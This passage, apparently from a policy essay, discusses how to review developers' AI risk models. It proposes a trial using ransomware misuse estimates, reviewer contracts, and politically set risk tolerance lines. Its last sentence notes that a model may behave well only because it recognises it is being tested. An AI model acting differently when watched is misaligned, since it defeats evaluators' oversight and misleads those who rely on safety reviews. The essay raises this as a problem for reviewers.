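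The sensible policy may therefore differ by risk. At a meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), experts favoured numerical estimates for the AI risks that researchers can model and systematic qualitative analysis for the rest. A reviewer can use even a poor numerical model to find out which assumption the conclusion depends on. But it is dangerous for a committee to compare the model's output with a threshold for tolerable risk as if that output were as reliable as an aircraft's failure rate.

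### What could start now

A trial could begin with ransomware or another common cybercrime, because formulas for estimating the risk exist and their results can be compared with past attacks. A developer would submit an executable risk model for one of its existing AI models, and two review groups would examine it without seeing each other's work. Comparing their findings would show how much a review depends on who carries it out. A mock committee could then choose the inputs and say what it would have decided. Since the AI model would already be on the market, the groups could take as long as they needed.

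Developers and reviewers could also agree on a first reference case without waiting for better data. It would specify which baselines to use, how to define an event and how to show the combined effect of several changes. A contract would be enough at first to give reviewers the right to ask questions and see test records, although a developer could withdraw from it. A compulsory charge and a committee with the power to refuse would need legislation.

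The tolerance line is partly a political choice. A government could set one now for the damage from cybercrime, because a mistake would show up in the yearly figures and ministers could correct it. A line for biological attacks would be much harder to apply. Clymer and colleagues call their own misuse calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and better estimates would require experiments on how much AI helps novices with the practical steps. A model may still behave well only because it recognises a test, so reviewers of misalignment claims will mostly have to keep working as METR does now.
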